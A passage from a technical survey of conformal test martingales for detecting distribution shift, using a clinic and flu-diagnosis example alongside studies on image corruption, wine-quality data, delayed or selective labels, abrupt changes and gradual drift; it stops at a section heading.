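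A concept shift that slightly changes the inputs is only slightly easier to detect than one that leaves them unchanged. The chance of detection exceeds the chance of a false alarm by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. If this distance is 0.001 for a single patient and patients are independent, the distance for 50 patients together is at most 0.05. A test with a 1% false-alarm probability therefore has at most a 6% chance of detecting the shift within 50 patients. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) uses total variation distance to prove a similar limit for models that rank stocks. Under a pure concept shift, no combination of the models' predicted errors detects the shift better than chance.

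Some methods estimate the missing errors instead. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces each true error with an estimate and calibrates the alarm threshold so that imperfect estimates don't cause too many false alarms. The method performed well on covariate, label and temporal shifts in real datasets. But because the estimates also come from the inputs, they can't reflect a concept shift that doesn't change the input distribution.

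### Assumptions that make inputs informative

The clinic can learn more from its inputs if it knows what kind of shift has occurred. In the earlier example, 10% of patients have flu, and 80% of flu patients and 20% of other patients have a fever. Fever is the only input, and the share of patients with one has risen from 26% to 38%. With a large reference set and the best bet, an input-only martingale detects this rise after about 133 patients.

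If the cause is a label shift, each disease still produces the same symptoms. When a fraction $\pi$ of patients have flu, the share with a fever is $0.2 + 0.6\pi$, so a share of 38% means 30% of patients now have flu. If the cause is a covariate shift, the probability of flu is still 31% for a patient with a fever and 2.7% for one without, so only 13% of patients have flu.

The best classifier before the shift predicts "no flu" for everyone, because even feverish patients probably don't have it. It is wrong for 10% of patients before the shift and for either 30% or 13% afterwards. More unlabelled patients would not help the clinic tell which, because the inputs have the same distribution in both cases. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that every method for estimating accuracy from unlabelled data depends on an assumption about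 the shift, and may fail when that assumption is false.

*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) tests for changes in label frequencies without observing labels, assuming that $P(X \mid Y)$ stays fixed. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* makes the same assumption and adds unlabelled inputs to a betting test by predicting their labels. Its false-alarm guarantee holds however inaccurate the predictions are. But if $P(X \mid Y)$ changes, for example because hay fever starts to cause high temperatures, a test that infers flu rates from temperature could report a rise in flu that had not happened.

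### Scores for images and sensors

Images have too many pixels to compare directly, so most input-only tests first use a neural network to reduce each image to one number, called a score. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from that list. After training on ordinary images, it usually reconstructs unusual ones badly, so the squared reconstruction error can serve as the score. A one-class network $\phi$ instead learns to place all the training images close to a fixed point $c$, and the score is the squared distance $\lVert \phi(x) - c \rVert^2$. A threshold on this distance sets a boundary around the ordinary images. The score can also be the entropy of a classifier's predictions, which is high when the classifier divides its probability among many labels.

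Each score misses a different kind of unusual image. An autoencoder may reconstruct a new but simple scene well. A one-class network may place a new object at the usual distance from $c$ but in a new direction. A classifier may confidently mistake a trailer for a bus. One remedy is to monitor several representations at once. Prinster and colleagues mention that Hindy and colleagues (2024) run multiple conformal martingales over different feature spaces to help diagnose problems in a running system.

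In an early experiment with the first two scores, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulated an emergency braking system in which a neural network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images. They trained the network and both detectors on 8,160 images with light rain, set from 0 to 20 on the simulator's scale of 100, and used 2,040 more images as a fixed reference set. In the test drives the rain gradually increased. It stayed at or below 20 in 108 drives and exceeded 20 in the other 92. In one of these 92, the distance error reached almost 11 metres, compared with an average of 0.56 metres in testing, and the car crashed.

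The autoencoder could produce several random reconstructions of the same image. For each frame, Cai and Koutsoukos generated 5, 10 or 20 reconstructions, computed a p-value for each and combined them with the simple mixture of power bets. They then kept a running total of the log evidence, subtracting a constant at each frame and resetting the total to zero whenever it became negative. With the one-class network, they computed one p-value per frame and applied the mixture to only the latest 5, 10 or 20 frames.

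Across the reported settings, each detector raised between 0 and 2 false alarms in the 108 drives with light rain and missed none of the 92 with heavier rain. Detection took 18 to 20 frames on average with the autoencoder and 12 to 21 with the one-class network, which is about a second or less at 20 frames per second.

These results are encouraging, but they don't establish a low false-alarm rate. Cai and Koutsoukos chose the alarm thresholds by a search that aimed for an average delay below 25 frames, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply. The drive with light rain that they describe in detail lasted 7 seconds. If the others were about as long, all 108 drives together lasted less than 13 minutes, and even a detector that raised no false alarms in that time could plausibly have a false-alarm rate of up to 14 per hour.

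In a second experiment, painted lines on the road were meant to steer a self-driving car off course. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 drives, but the car crashed in only 69. An alarm showed that the images were unusual but didn't mean the car was about to crash.

### Overlapping video frames

Consecutive video frames show nearly the same scene, but the martingale counts each one as an independent observation, so the evidence can rise even if nothing in the environment has changed. Suppose a car's camera records 20 frames per second, and the car stops for one second at a scene with a p-value of 0.05. The scene is only mildly unusual, since 5% of ordinary scenes have a p-value of 0.05 or less. The power bet with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ multiplies the evidence by $1/(2\sqrt{0.05}) = \sqrt5 \approx 2.2$ for every frame, so evidence that starts at 1 passes 100 after six frames and reaches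 $5^{10}$, almost ten million, after 20.

This alarm is correct in that the frames are not exchangeable, but it is useless to someone who wants to know whether the weather has changed.

Cai and Koutsoukos noticed that correlated frames make the martingale grow continuously during ordinary driving, so they used only a short window of frames with the one-class network. The window prevents evidence from accumulating over a whole drive, but a single unusual scene can still fill it. Assuming that frames within a short window are exchangeable, as they do, does not solve this problem, because near-copies of one scene can be exchangeable with one another and still all have small p-values.

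The autoencoder's multiple reconstructions have the same weakness. Cai and Koutsoukos treat their p-values as independent, but all the reconstructions in a set come from the same frame. If ten reconstructions of an ordinary frame all had a p-value of 0.05, the simple mixture would produce evidence of about 2,100 from that one frame. In one drive with light rain, the autoencoder reconstructed a speed-limit sign badly, and the evidence rose until the car passed the sign.

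Reference images can overlap too. If the 2,040 reference images had been every frame from 7-second drives, they would have come from only about 15 drives, and the set would contain far fewer independent scenes than images.

A simple remedy is to rank fewer frames. If frames five seconds apart are nearly independent, the car can use one frame in 100 for both the reference set and the test. At a growth rate of 0.5 nats per frame, the martingale reaches 100 after about 9 of these frames, or 45 seconds. That may be fast enough to detect a dirty lens, but not to prevent a collision. For an emergency brake, a designer may have to give up the theoretical bound on the false-alarm rate and instead measure the rate over many hours of ordinary driving.

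### Betting on a classifier's entropy

A classifier already computes the probabilities needed for entropy, so this score requires no additional network. If the classifier gives label $y$ the probability $f_y(x)$, the entropy is

$$Z = -\sum_y f_y(x) \ln f_y(x).$$

In the clinic, probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39, and probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have an entropy of 0.95.

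*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) uses entropies to detect a shift and correct the classifier without labels. The method first estimates the distribution function $F_s$ of the entropies from unlabelled data collected before the shift. A new entropy $Z$ then has rank $u = F_s(Z)$, which is close to 1 when the classifier is unusually uncertain. The bet has the same form as the Simple Jumper's, $1 + \varepsilon(u - 0.5)$, but an online learning algorithm chooses $\varepsilon$ between −2 and 2 from the earlier ranks.

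The bet also gives an estimate of how the entropies have changed. Any betting function is the density of some distribution on $[0,1]$, and the distribution function of this one is

$$Q(u) = \tfrac12 \varepsilon u^2 + \left(1 - \tfrac12 \varepsilon\right) u.$$

If the bet matches the new entropies, $Q(u)$ is the rank of an image's entropy among them. The method sets the image's target to the entropy with this rank in the old distribution, $\tilde Z = F_s^{-1}(Q(u))$. For example, if $\varepsilon = 1$ and an image's entropy is at the 80th percentile of the old distribution, then $Q(0.8) = 0.72$ and the target is the 72nd percentile. The method slightly adjusts the classifier to reduce the squared difference between $Z$ and $\tilde Z$, then moves on to the next image. If nothing has changed, $\varepsilon$ stays near zero and the classifier stays nearly the same.

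Many earlier methods minimized entropy. This can improve accuracy, but a classifier can also reach zero entropy by giving every image the same label with complete certainty. In a simulated problem with two classes, Bar and colleagues found that the minimum-entropy classifier did this even without a shift. Matching the old entropies instead kept the original decision boundary when nothing had changed and effectively restored the original accuracy after the inputs had shifted.

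The main test used ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with 15 types of corruption, such as blur and changes in brightness. With the severest corruptions, entropy matching raised the average accuracy of one classifier, a vision transformer, from 51.65% to 67.36%, while the best competing method reached 64.14%. With a second classifier, a ResNet50, entropy matching was only slightly ahead of the best competing method, at 38.90% against 38.63%. Without adaptation, the martingale grew strongly even for the mildest change in brightness, but with adaptation its growth levelled off, as it should if the classifier's entropies return to their old distribution.

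Low evidence after adaptation therefore shows only that the entropies look normal again. If a classifier swapped its probabilities for colds and flu, each patient's entropy would stay the same. A clinic that wants to monitor its inputs should compute the entropies with a frozen copy of the classifier, because each adjustment changes the score.

Bar and colleagues assume that $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same, and their experiments corrupt images from an otherwise unchanged population. If the population changes, entropy matching can do harm. The classifier described earlier correctly gives its top diagnosis a probability of 0.9 for younger patients and 0.6 for older ones. When the share of older patients rises from 20% to 60%, the average entropy rises from 0.51 to 0.73. The classifier is still right to be less certain about older patients, but entropy matching would push it to be more certain.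 Bar and colleagues warn that a label shift may trigger unnecessary adaptation. They suggest weighting the old entropies by the ratio of new to old label frequencies, which users would have to estimate without labels.

Later work has concentrated on detection. Bar and colleagues treat the estimated $F_s$ as exact, which can cause false alarms with a small reference set. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, correct for this by subtracting a penalty from each bet, as described earlier. In its simplest form, the bet becomes

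$$1 + \eta(\hat p - 0.5) - |\eta|\,\epsilon_n, \qquad \epsilon_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimated rank, $\eta$ is the size of the bet, $n$ is the number of reference scores and $\delta$ is the allowed chance that $F_s$ is off by more than $\epsilon_n$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the average rank must move from 0.5 by more than 0.039 with 1,000 reference images and by more than 0.27 with 20 before such a bet can grow. On ImageNet-C, this method generally detected corruption faster than an ordinary conformal martingale when it had at least 500 reference images.

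Kuang and Xia avoid this penalty by using exact rank probabilities, so their method works with much smaller reference sets. They tested entropies on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, which were severely corrupted from the first test image onward. The table gives the number of images each method needed to detect the corruption in 80% of runs.

| Method | 20 reference images | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
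| Exact probabilities, bet on the average rank | 28 | 23 | 20 |
| Exact probabilities, average of two bets | 40 | 28 | 26 |
| Growing reference set | 176 | 61 | 40 |
| Fixed reference set with penalty | more than 5,000 | 3,757 | 94 |

The second bet tests whether ranks have moved towards both ends or towards the middle. It would help if, for example, a new camera made easy images easier and hard images harder but left the average rank at 0.5. In simulations where scores spread out symmetrically, bets on the average rank almost never detected the change within 1,000 observations, while the second bet almost always did. The average of the two bets also detected the change, and it keeps its false-alarm bound because both bets use the same ranks.

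Liu and colleagues changed the penalized method's betting rule. When severe corruption followed 8,000 clean ImageNet images, their detector had a median delay of 51 images, compared with 245 for the method of Shaer and colleagues. Both methods used 1,000 reference images.

Similar tests could monitor language models. Shaer and colleagues mention the confidence that a language model states in words as a possible score, but they test their method only on simulated data and images. This score may take only a few values, such as 80%, 90% and 95%, which would create many ties and discard information. The provider may also update the model, which could change the stated confidence even if users' questions stayed the same. Like entropy, stated confidence can't show that the correct answer to an unchanged question has changed.

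### Labels that arrive late

If labels eventually arrive, the clinic can run a second martingale on them. The clinic updates the input martingale as soon as each patient arrives, and updates the labelled martingale when the laboratory result is ready, ranking the patient as usual. A lag of $d$ patients does not change the labelled martingale's growth rate, but it adds $d$ to the detection delay for any shift that is visible only through the labels.

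Suppose 40 patients arrive each day and results take three days, so $d = 120$. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 1%, the clinic gives each martingale half of it and raises an alarm when either reaches 200 instead of 100. In the earlier example, a new case definition lowered the share of exposed patients diagnosed with flu from 90% to 60%, and bets on the labels within each input gained up to 0.156 nats per patient. At that rate, the labelled martingale needs about 34 patients to reach 200, and with the lag the alarm comes after about 154 patients. Giving the labelled martingale the whole 1% would bring the alarm forward by only about 4 patients, so the wait for laboratory results adds far more delay than splitting the 1% does.

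The health campaign brought in more exposed patients, which allowed bets on the inputs to gain 0.193 nats. The input martingale would detect this shift after about 27 patients, before any label from the new period had arrived. At that point the labelled martingale is bound to be low, so its value can't show whether $P(Y \mid X)$ has also changed. A diagnosis that compares the two martingales, as in the monitoring system of Prinster and colleagues, should use the same patients for both.

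The clinic can divide the 1% unequally. If it is mainly worried about a concept shift, it can allow 0.1% for the inputs and 0.9% for the labels, which sets the alarm levels at 1,000 and about 111.

As with martingales built from different scores, splitting the false-alarm probability is safe, but averaging generally requires adjusters. Adjusters are needed here because the clinic already knows the inputs of patients whose labels are pending. If the classifier is unsure about many of them, their prediction errors will probably be large, so the clinic can partly predict whether the labelled evidence is about to rise or fall. Someone could stop the test just before a fall, and the expected value of the evidence at that moment could exceed 1 even without a shift. Choe and Ramdas treat evaluating forecasts made several steps ahead as another case of combining evidence based on different information.

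The reversed version of Vovk's split, which tests the inputs and then the labels within each input, is an exception because all its p-values are independent and uniform under exchangeability. This remains true when some of them arrive late, so the clinic may average the current value of the input martingale and the delayed value of the label martingale. The average is at least 100 whenever either martingale reaches 200, so an alarm at 100 never comes later than it would if the allowed false-alarm probability were split equally between the two martingales.

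Lags that differ between patients can cause another problem. Suppose the laboratory reports positive flu tests after one day and negative ones after five. If the clinic processes results as they come in, the first four days of results are all positive, and the later arrival of negative ones looks like a label shift. The clinic can avoid this by processing patients in the order of their visits, five days after each visit. If the lag is unrelated to the patient or the diagnosis, processing results as they arrive doesn't cause this problem.

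An early but incomplete label may shorten the wait. For stock rankings, *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* proposes using outcomes from part of the forecast period to get around the limits of input-only monitoring. The clinic could similarly use a rapid test while it waits for the laboratory. This would help only with shifts that change the rapid test's results.

### Labels for only some patients

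Many organisations obtain labels for only a selection of cases. If $r(x, y)$ is the probability that a patient with input $x$ and diagnosis $y$ receives a laboratory test, the density of the labelled patients is proportional to

$$r(x, y)\, p(x, y).$$

A martingale run on the labelled patients checks whether their distribution changes, and that distribution depends on both the patient population and who gets tested. The martingale can therefore respond to a change in who receives a test, and it can miss a change among patients who rarely receive one.

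Suppose the classifier is confident about 80% of patients and misdiagnoses 5% of them. It is unsure about the other 20% and misdiagnoses 20% of those, so its overall error rate is 8%. At first the clinic tests everyone. Then, to save money, it tests only the patients about whom the classifier is unsure. The error rate among labelled patients jumps from 8% to 20%, and a martingale that records only whether each diagnosis is right can reach 100 after about 64 labelled patients, although neither the patients nor the classifier has changed.

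If the clinic had followed the second policy from the start, the labelled patients would all have come from the same group and this false shift would not have occurred. But if the error rate among confident predictions then rose from 5% to 25%, the overall error rate would triple from 8% to 24%, and the labelled data would not show it because patients with confident predictions are not tested. The classifier's confidence might not change either, so the input martingale could also stay low.

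Random labelling avoids both problems. If the clinic tests each patient with probability 10%, regardless of symptoms, prediction or diagnosis, the labelled patients are a random sample of all patients. Under exchangeability their order remains random, and any change in $P(X, Y)$ also appears in the sample. However, detection takes longer. When the overall error rate rises from 8% to 24%, the martingale needs about 39 labelled patients to detect the change, which means waiting for about 390 arrivals.

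The clinic may still test some groups more often, as long as it chooses at random within each group and ranks patients only against others in the same group. It could test 30% of the patients with unsure predictions and 5% of those with confident ones, which is again 10% of all patients. If it bets only on the confident group, it needs about 20 labelled patients to detect the rise from 5% to 25%, or about 510 arrivals. Testing 10% of each group would take only about 260 arrivals, because twice as many of the affected patients would be tested. Testing uncertain cases more often is a sensible way to find individual errors, but it slows the detection of new errors among confident predictions.

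Missing results can undo the randomization. If the clinic selects patients at random but those who feel better don't return for the test, who gets labelled again depends on the diagnosis. A change in how many return, perhaps because the clinic starts sending reminders, could then look like a change in the disease.

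## Abrupt change and gradual drift

A new strain of flu can raise the average temperature of a clinic's patients within days, while a thermometer that slowly goes out of adjustment raises each reading by a tiny amount. A conformal martingale can detect both changes. As the reference set grows, it gradually includes more readings from after a sudden change, until new readings look normal, but it always lags behind a drift that continues.

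### Absorption after an abrupt change

Suppose that the first $m$ patients have score density $g_0$ and all later ones have density $g_1$. The score is fixed, and every patient enters the reference set. After $n$ patients, the reference scores have a density of about

$$M_n = \frac{m}{n}\, g_0 + \left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right) g_1.$$

The next score comes from $g_1$, but the martingale ranks it against $M_n$ and not against $g_0$. With the ideal bet, the growth rate is therefore $D(g_1 \,\|\, M_n)$, which shrinks as $M_n$ approaches $g_1$. In large samples, adding up these rates from the change onwards gives

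$$\mathbb{E} \ln S_n \approx m\, D(g_0 \,\|\, M_n) + (n-m)\, D(g_1 \,\|\, M_n).$$

This holds because the right-hand side is zero when $n = m$ and its derivative with respect to $n$ is $D(g_1 \,\|\, M_n)$. Dividing the right-hand side by $n$ gives the weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence between the old and new score distributions, which is the average of their divergences from the mixture, weighted by each distribution's share of the mixture.

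The table applies this to temperatures that change from N(0,1) to N(1,1) after 20 patients. The last two columns give the expected log evidence in nats.

| New patients | New share of the reference set | Growth rate | Growing set | Very large fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 0.111 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 60 | 75% | 0.033 | 6.8 | 30 |
| 180 | 90% | 0.006 | 8.5 | 90 |

The expected log evidence reaches 4.6 nats, equivalent to evidence of 100, after about 21 new patients with the growing set and about 9 with the fixed set.

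### The evidence ceiling

As $n$ grows, the second term of the formula vanishes and the expected log evidence approaches its upper limit, $m\, D(g_0 \,\|\, g_1)$. For a rise of one standard deviation, this limit is $m/2$ nats, which is 2.5 nats when five patients precede the change and 10 nats when 20 do. With only five, the expected log evidence never reaches 4.6 nats, however many patients arrive after the change.

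The ceiling also holds exactly, for any sample size and any bet. A second stream in which all the scores, including the first $m$, come from $g_1$ would be exchangeable, so the evidence would have an expected value of 1 in that stream. The expected logarithm of the evidence in the real stream therefore cannot exceed the divergence between the two streams. That divergence is $m\, D(g_0 \,\|\, g_1)$, because the streams differ only in their first $m$ scores.

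The initial growth rate of the evidence is the divergence of the new distribution from the old, but the ceiling depends on the divergence of the old from the new. If the standard deviation of prediction errors doubles, the evidence at first grows by up to 0.81 nats per patient, but each old patient adds only 0.32 nats to the ceiling. If the standard deviation halves, the evidence at first grows by up to 0.32 nats per patient, and each old patient adds 0.81 nats to the ceiling. If some old scores can no longer occur after the change, the divergence of the old distribution from the new is infinite and the evidence can keep growing, though only logarithmically.

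An average below 4.6 nats does not rule out an alarm in a lucky run. Kuang and Xia limit the probability of detection directly. However long the stream, a test that works for all distributions can do no better than the best test of whether the old observations came from the new distribution. For a rise of $\mu$ standard deviations after $m$ old observations, the probability of an alarm is at most

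$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{m}\,\mu - \Phi^{-1}(1 - \alpha)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\alpha$ is the permitted probability of a false alarm. With $\alpha = 1\%$ and $\mu = 1$, the limit is 46% for five old patients and 98% for 20.

The ceiling does not explain every missed change. In the simulation where Podkopaev and Ramdas raised the share of one class from 25% to 75% after 100 observations, a score that recorded only the class would have had a ceiling of about 55 nats. Most of their martingales still missed the shift, which suggests that the cause was the score or the bet.

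### Early data-stream tests and the Wine Quality experiments

Volkhonskiy and colleagues credit Shen-Shyang Ho with the first use of conformal martingales to detect change points. Ho proposed two tests in *A Martingale Framework for Concept Change Detection in Time-Varying Data Streams* (2005). One raises an alarm when the martingale's value is high, and the other when its value changes by a large amount. Under some assumptions, the second has a lower theoretical probability of a false alarm. Both detected changes in streams simulated from two synthetic and three benchmark datasets.

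In a companion paper, *On the Detection of Concept Changes in Time-Varying Data Stream* (2012), Ho and Wechsler showed that the first test approximates the sequential probability ratio test, a classical method that collects data until the likelihood ratio between two hypotheses is decisive. They used its theory to estimate the average detection delay. The project's web page, *Detecting Changes in Data Streams by Testing Exchangeability*, lists a longer journal article from 2010 in which they used the martingale to decide when to update a support vector machine, a type of classifier. This classifier compared favourably with one trained on a sliding window of recent data.

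Absorption is easy to see in the experiments of Vovk and colleagues on the Wine Quality dataset, which contains 4,898 white wines and 1,599 red ones. They trained models on white wines to predict quality ratings, then ran each martingale on about 1,100 held-out white wines, followed by either 1,599 red wines or 1,599 more white ones. With a random forest as the model, the signed residual as the score and the Simple Jumper as the bet, the evidence reached about $10^{70}$ on the red wines but shrank on the white ones.

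With the absolute residual, the martingale grew more slowly, and in one of three runs it stopped growing around the 2,000th observation. By then about 45% of the reference set was red. An ideal bettor could still have gained a little, but the Simple Jumper's bets have a fixed size and lose once the average p-value is within about 0.04 of 0.5.

In a second experiment, Vovk and colleagues placed 1,000 white wines before 1,000 red ones and repeated the test 1,000 times with different random selections. The table gives the median number of red wines before the evidence reached 100.

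| Prediction model | Signed residual | Absolute residual |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 55 | 88 |
| Random forest | 70 | 222 |
| Nearest neighbour | 92 | 192 |
| Support vector regression | 156 | 720 |

Absorption affected the slow tests most. By the 720th red wine, 42% of the reference set was red, and in at least a quarter of the runs with that score and model, the martingale never reached 100. With a score that ignored quality ratings and measured only the distance to the nearest training wine, the martingale reached 100 after a median of 29 red wines. This result shows that red wines differ chemically from white ones, but not that a model predicts their quality badly.

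### Fixed reference sets of limited size

If the clinic ranks new patients against a very large fixed set, the evidence after an abrupt change grows at a constant rate without limit. For a fixed set of ordinary size, with $r$ reference scores, the previous argument gives a ceiling of $r\, D(g_0 \,\|\, g_1)$. With 1,000 reference patients, the ceiling is 500 nats for a rise of one standard deviation, which is far above any practical alarm level, but only 5 nats for a rise of 0.1 standard deviations.

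In the exact method of Kuang and Xia, the limit appears because the probabilities that the bettor bets against adapt to the earlier ranks. The average signal from the $t$th new patient is only a fraction

$$\frac{r+1}{r+t}$$

of the signal from the first. With 1,000 reference patients, half the signal has gone after about 1,000 new ones, just as if they had entered the reference set.

An ideal bettor therefore loses no information, when the comparison set absorbs new observations, that an exact test with the same old observations could keep. A growing set records how the new scores fall among the old ones and how they rank among themselves. If the change is abrupt and complete, the ranking of the new scores among themselves is random and carries no information. A fixed set makes betting easier, because simple bets work badly on a growing set when the signal fades. After a long quiet period,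 a growing set can be better than a fixed one, since it contains more old patients.

Shaer and colleagues avoid the fading signal in a different way. Their conditional conformal martingale penalises each bet, as described earlier, to allow for errors of up to $\epsilon$ in the estimated ranks. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the reference set keeps the errors within this margin, and bets on unshifted patients then stay fair or unfavourable however many patients arrive.

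Because the margin stays the same throughout the stream, the growth rate does not fade. Shaer and colleagues prove that if a shift moves the average rank by more than the margin, the test eventually detects it with probability 1. If $\Delta$ is the excess over the margin, the expected delay is of order

$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2} \ln \frac{1}{\alpha \Delta}.$$

This is compatible with Kuang and Xia's limit because the guarantee allows a probability $\delta$ that the reference set is unrepresentative. With such a set, the evidence may grow without bound even if the distribution has not changed.

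The margin also prevents the test from detecting small shifts. With 1,000 reference patients and $\delta = 0.1$, a rise of 0.1 standard deviations moves the average rank from 0.5 to only 0.528, and that change is smaller than the margin of 0.039. The clinic would need about 1,900 reference patients before the test could detect that rise.

Tied scores are a more serious problem. Kuang and Xia ran the published software on fair coin tosses, with 1,000 tosses as the reference set and no shift, and it raised a false alarm in all 5,000 runs. The software gives every tail a rank of about 0.5 and every head a rank of 1, so the average rank is 0.75 instead of 0.5. A clinic that scores diagnoses as right or wrong must therefore break ties at random. Kuang and Xia's own test does this, and its false-alarm rate was 3.4%, below the permitted 5%.

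Kuang and Xia also compared the methods on normal data with 1,000 reference observations. The table shows how many observations each method needed after the change began to detect it in 80% of runs, again at a 5% level. Changes are in standard deviations.

| Change in the mean | Exact probabilities | Fixed set with penalty | Growing set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 2 at the start | 11 | 13 | 19 |
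| Jump of 2 after about 200 observations | 27 | 34 | 38 |
| Jump of 2 after about 600 observations | 43 | 55 | 61 |
| Jump of 2 after about 4,000 observations | 113 | 147 | 167 |
| Rise of 0.015 per observation | 68 | 77 | 76 |
| Rise of 0.03 per observation | 44 | 49 | 52 |
| Rise of 0.05 per observation | 33 | 37 | 40 |

The growing set was usually slowest, but contamination can explain little of the difference in the first row, because less than 2% of the reference set was new after 19 new observations. The limits on the bets probably mattered more. In the settings that Kuang and Xia used, one observation could multiply the evidence by at most about 1.5 with the exact method, 1.43 with the penalty and 1.25 with the growing set. At 1.25 per observation, reaching an alarm level of 20 takes at least 14 observations.

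Contamination is much clearer in an illustration by Shaer and colleagues, which uses 100 reference observations, then 300 ordinary ones, then 2,000 from N(1,1). After the change, the average rank against the fixed reference set should stay at about 0.76. Against the growing set, it should fall to 0.63 after 400 post-change observations and to 0.54 by the end.

### Gradual drift

Now suppose the clinic's thermometer drifts, so that the average reading rises by $d = 0.001$ standard deviations with each patient, starting with the first. After $t$ patients the readings follow N($dt$, 1). With a very large fixed reference set from before the drift, the ideal bet gains $(dt)^2/2$ nats, and for a small drift the total is about

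$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \frac{(ds)^2}{2} \approx \frac{d^2 t^3}{6}.$$

This reaches 4.6 nats after about 300 patients, when the thermometer reads 0.3 standard deviations too high.

With a growing reference set that starts empty, the reference readings are on average $dt/2$ too high, because they come from all stages of the drift. If we ignore the slight widening of their distribution, the newest reading differs from them by $dt/2$. The growth rate is then $d^2t^2/8$, and the total is about

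$$\frac{d^2 t^3}{24},$$

which takes about 480 patients to reach 4.6 nats. If the growing set starts with 1,000 readings from before the drift, it takes about 323.

After a jump, readings stay at their new level, so each new patient added to the reference set narrows the gap between that set and new readings. During a steady drift, the readings keep rising and the reference average rises only half as fast, so the gap widens without limit. Starting the growing reference set empty cuts the growth rate to a quarter, but the total rises with the cube of time, so the delay is only about 1.6 times as long.

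These delays assume that the bettor knows the speed of the drift. For a rise of 0.015 per observation and an alarm level of 20, the same formula gives a delay of about 43 observations when the fixed set is very large. The methods in the table had to learn their bets, and they needed 68 to 77 observations to detect the drift in 80% of runs. The penalized method has an additional delay when the drift is slow. With the clinic's drift of 0.001, the average rank stays within the method's margin for about the first 137 patients, and during that time the method's bets lose on average.

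### Drift that stops, retraining and sliding windows

Once a drift stops, the change is complete, and new readings look less unusual as the growing reference set fills with similar ones. Suppose the thermometer drifts for the clinic's first 300 patients and then stays 0.3 standard deviations too high. The expected log evidence is about 1.1 nats when the drift stops. It can still rise afterwards, because the early readings remain lower than the new ones, but it can never exceed 4.5 nats, just short of the alarm level. Another 1,000 patients before the drift would have raised this limit by 45 nats.

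Retraining can hide a drift in a similar way. If the clinic retrains its model every 300 patients and starts a new reference set each time, the martingale compares patients only within one period, and the drift yields about 1.1 nats per period. If the clinic carries the evidence over between periods, detection takes more than 1,300 patients. If it instead resets the evidence to 1 each time, the expected log evidence never comes near the alarm level. A hidden drift may be acceptable if the new model corrects for it, but a thermometer fault would go unnoticed until it affected something other than the model's predictions.

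A sliding window ranks each patient against only the latest $w$ patients. Under a steady drift of $d$ per patient, this keeps the gap between a new patient and the window's average constant at about $dw/2$. For a window of 200, the ideal bet gains 0.005 nats per patient, and the evidence reaches 100 after about 1,050 patients. After an abrupt rise of one standard deviation, the bet with a window of 100 can gain about 15 nats in total before the window contains only patients from after the rise, and it gains nothing after that.

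Sliding windows also break the false-alarm bound, because the p-values are no longer independent. With a window of one, the clinic compares each patient only with the previous one. If the second patient is warmer than the first, the third is warmer than the second with probability 1/3, not 1/2, so a bettor who knows this can profit even though nothing has changed. Separate blocks avoid the problem because the clinic compares each patient with everyone since the block began, but it no longer compares patients with those in earlier blocks.

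### Evidence lost before a late change

A bettor who keeps betting while nothing changes usually loses, and has to recover those losses after a change before the evidence can reach 100. Under the power bet with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the evidence falls by an average of 0.19 nats per ordinary patient. If temperatures rise by one standard deviation after 1,000 patients, the martingale has to recover about 190 nats. At 0.42 nats per new patient, reaching 100 takes about 460 patients, compared with 11 if the change comes at the start. The delay grows in proportion to the length of the period before the change.

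The Simple Jumper loses far less because it keeps part of its capital out of the bets. Vovk and colleagues simulated it on a million p-values with no change, and its median final value was $10^{-1720}$, a loss of about 0.004 nats per observation. At that rate, it loses about 40 nats over 10,000 patients. Since no single bet can multiply this martingale by more than 1.5, it needs at least 98 more patients to recover that loss.

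One remedy is to bet only when there is a reason to, since a constant betting function of 1 is always valid and leaves the evidence unchanged. Eliades and Papadopoulos (2022), in *A Betting Function for addressing Concept Drift with Conformal Martingales*, observed that martingales which fall close to zero detect concept drift late or miss it. Their betting function, called Cautious, therefore places no bets while there is no sign of a change. *ICM Ensemble with Novel Betting Functions for Concept Drift* (2024) applies an ensemble of inductive conformal martingales to the same problem. Shaer and colleagues similarly skip any bet whose size is below 0.1. Liu and colleagues point out that a higher threshold preserves more evidence before the change but slows the reaction after it.

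Even with this precaution, in simulations by Liu and colleagues, the penalized method's median delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation grew from 24 observations when the change was immediate to 216 when it came after 4,000 observations. Liu and colleagues, like Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, reserve part of the starting capital for a new bettor at every step, so the delay added by a late change grows only with the logarithm of the waiting time.

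Vovk and colleagues instead train three models on different parts of the training data, run a martingale for each, and use two kinds of alarm. They retrain when two of the three martingales reach 100, or when two reach 400,000 times their lowest earlier value. The 400,000 rule is a version of CUSUM, which ignores losses before the low point. If the distribution has not changed, each martingale has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so the probability that two do is at most 1.5%. In simulations, each CUSUM alarm had a false-alarm probability below 1% over a million observations, which again gives at most 1.5% for two of three. The total false-alarm probability is therefore at most 3% for a model that processes no more than a million observations.

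With the Simple Jumper's usual losses, the CUSUM alarm becomes faster than the ordinary alarm when the change comes after about 2,100 observations. In the experiment with 1,000 white wines followed by red ones, a CUSUM alarm with a threshold of 10,000 had nearly the same median delays as an ordinary alarm with a threshold of 100.

### Temporary and recurring shifts

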